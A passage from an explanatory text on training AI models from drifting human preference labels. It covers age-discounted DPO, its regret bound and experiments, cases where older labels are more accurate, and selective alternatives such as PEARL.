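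### Discounting labels by age

Relabelling is expensive, so a developer may prefer to keep all the labels and give older ones less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed this idea for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's score from how much likelier the policy has become to write it:

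score = τ × log [π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt)]

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Ordinary DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Son and colleagues' version, non-stationary DPO, adds a discount γ between 0 and 1:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(score of winner − score of loser)

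The sum runs over the recorded pairs, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry formula. T is the present and t is when the rater made the choice, so labels from the latest period, T − 1, have a weight of 1. With a discount of 0.95 a week, a label 20 weeks older has a weight of 0.36.

Discounting puts a permanent limit on how much the developer can learn from old data. If the developer collects the same number of labels every week, a weekly discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective sample size of at most 39 weeks of labels, however many years the records cover.

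Son and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns, by present preferences, than the best policy would. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features that determine a score, B limits the total change in preferences over the whole period, and n is the number of labels. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Standard bounds for unchanging preferences shrink as n^(−1/2), so they need only four times as much.

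The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, that every period has enough labels, and that the reference policy covers all the relevant features. It also assumes that the developer knows B and sets the discount to 1 − √(B / (dT)). With 8 features (d), 100 periods (T) and a B of 2, the discount is 0.95. If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows with the data, so collecting labels for longer doesn't shrink the bound.

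Son and colleagues created the drift in all their experiments themselves:

- In a small synthetic problem, the weights on eight features changed gradually over the middle third of 100 periods. Discounting beat ordinary DPO and worked about equally well with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97.
- In a test with survey questions, the preferred answers moved gradually from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
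- In another test, one reward model labelled the earlier pairs and a different one labelled the later pairs. Discounting made little difference when the two disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer.
- In the last, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. In this test and the previous one, discounting gained as much as 20 points when most preferences reversed shortly before the present.

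The last three experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Adding the date to each prompt, so the model could learn the change itself, didn't help much in the survey test.

The drift in these experiments was much larger than anything researchers have observed in real comparisons of AI answers. The drift on Chatbot Arena was in absolute verdicts, but DPO trains only on comparisons. Discounting old labels is easier to justify when they are thumbs-up ratings or scores, or when a relabelled sample shows that comparisons have changed too.

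### When the old labels are the better ones

Son and colleagues conclude that discounting old labels does no harm when preferences haven't drifted. They tested this on data whose labels all came from the same source, so the recent labels were as accurate as the old ones. But if answers become harder to judge, the old labels may be more accurate, and discounting them would then give the most weight to the least accurate labels.

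In the earlier example, raters chose the correct program over a polished, faulty one 86% of the time when both were short and 44% of the time when both were long. Suppose a reward model that can't distinguish short programs from long ones is trained on equal numbers of old labels for short programs and new labels for long ones. If all labels count equally, the correct program wins 65% of the comparisons, and the model gives it the higher score. If each label's weight is instead multiplied by 0.95 for every week of age, the correct program's weighted share falls to 55% when the old labels are 20 weeks older than the new ones. When they are 45 weeks older, the share falls to 48%, and the model gives the faulty program the higher score. The same reversal could happen if a company replaced specialist raters with cheaper generalists.

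Discounting can also erase what only the old labels contain, such as how much raters value a saturated criterion.

*ANML* (2026) tested giving labels less weight as they age, using a small wine dataset. This didn't help on data that didn't change. When the researchers made older labels more likely to be out of date, the weighting reduced the error from 14.4% to 12.6% at a moderate rate of change. At higher rates, so many labels were wrong that every method failed. *ANML* also points out that a change in the inputs alone doesn't make old labels wrong, so age is a poor reason to discount them in that case.

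Preferences may also change in only some respects. Someone who starts to want shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones, but discounting old labels by age weakens the evidence for both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a more selective method for a system that chooses which language model's answer to show each user. When a user's rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, the system becomes less certain only about the combination of features involved. It then tries other answers where that uncertainty matters.

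In a test on 1,500 people's ratings of answers by 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference, the method scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old data or keep only the most recent. But it responds to a surprising rating in the same way whether the cause is a changed preference, random noise or a rater who missed an error.

A developer can choose a discount by training with several values, including 1, and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. If those labels are ordinary recent verdicts, the developer will pick the discount that best reproduces the raters' current mistakes. The held-out labels should come from people who share current users' standards but have enough time and expertise to find the flaws. If training on labels from an earlier period best predicts these careful judgements, the developer can give that period the most weight.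 Son and colleagues note that their formula can be centred on any date.
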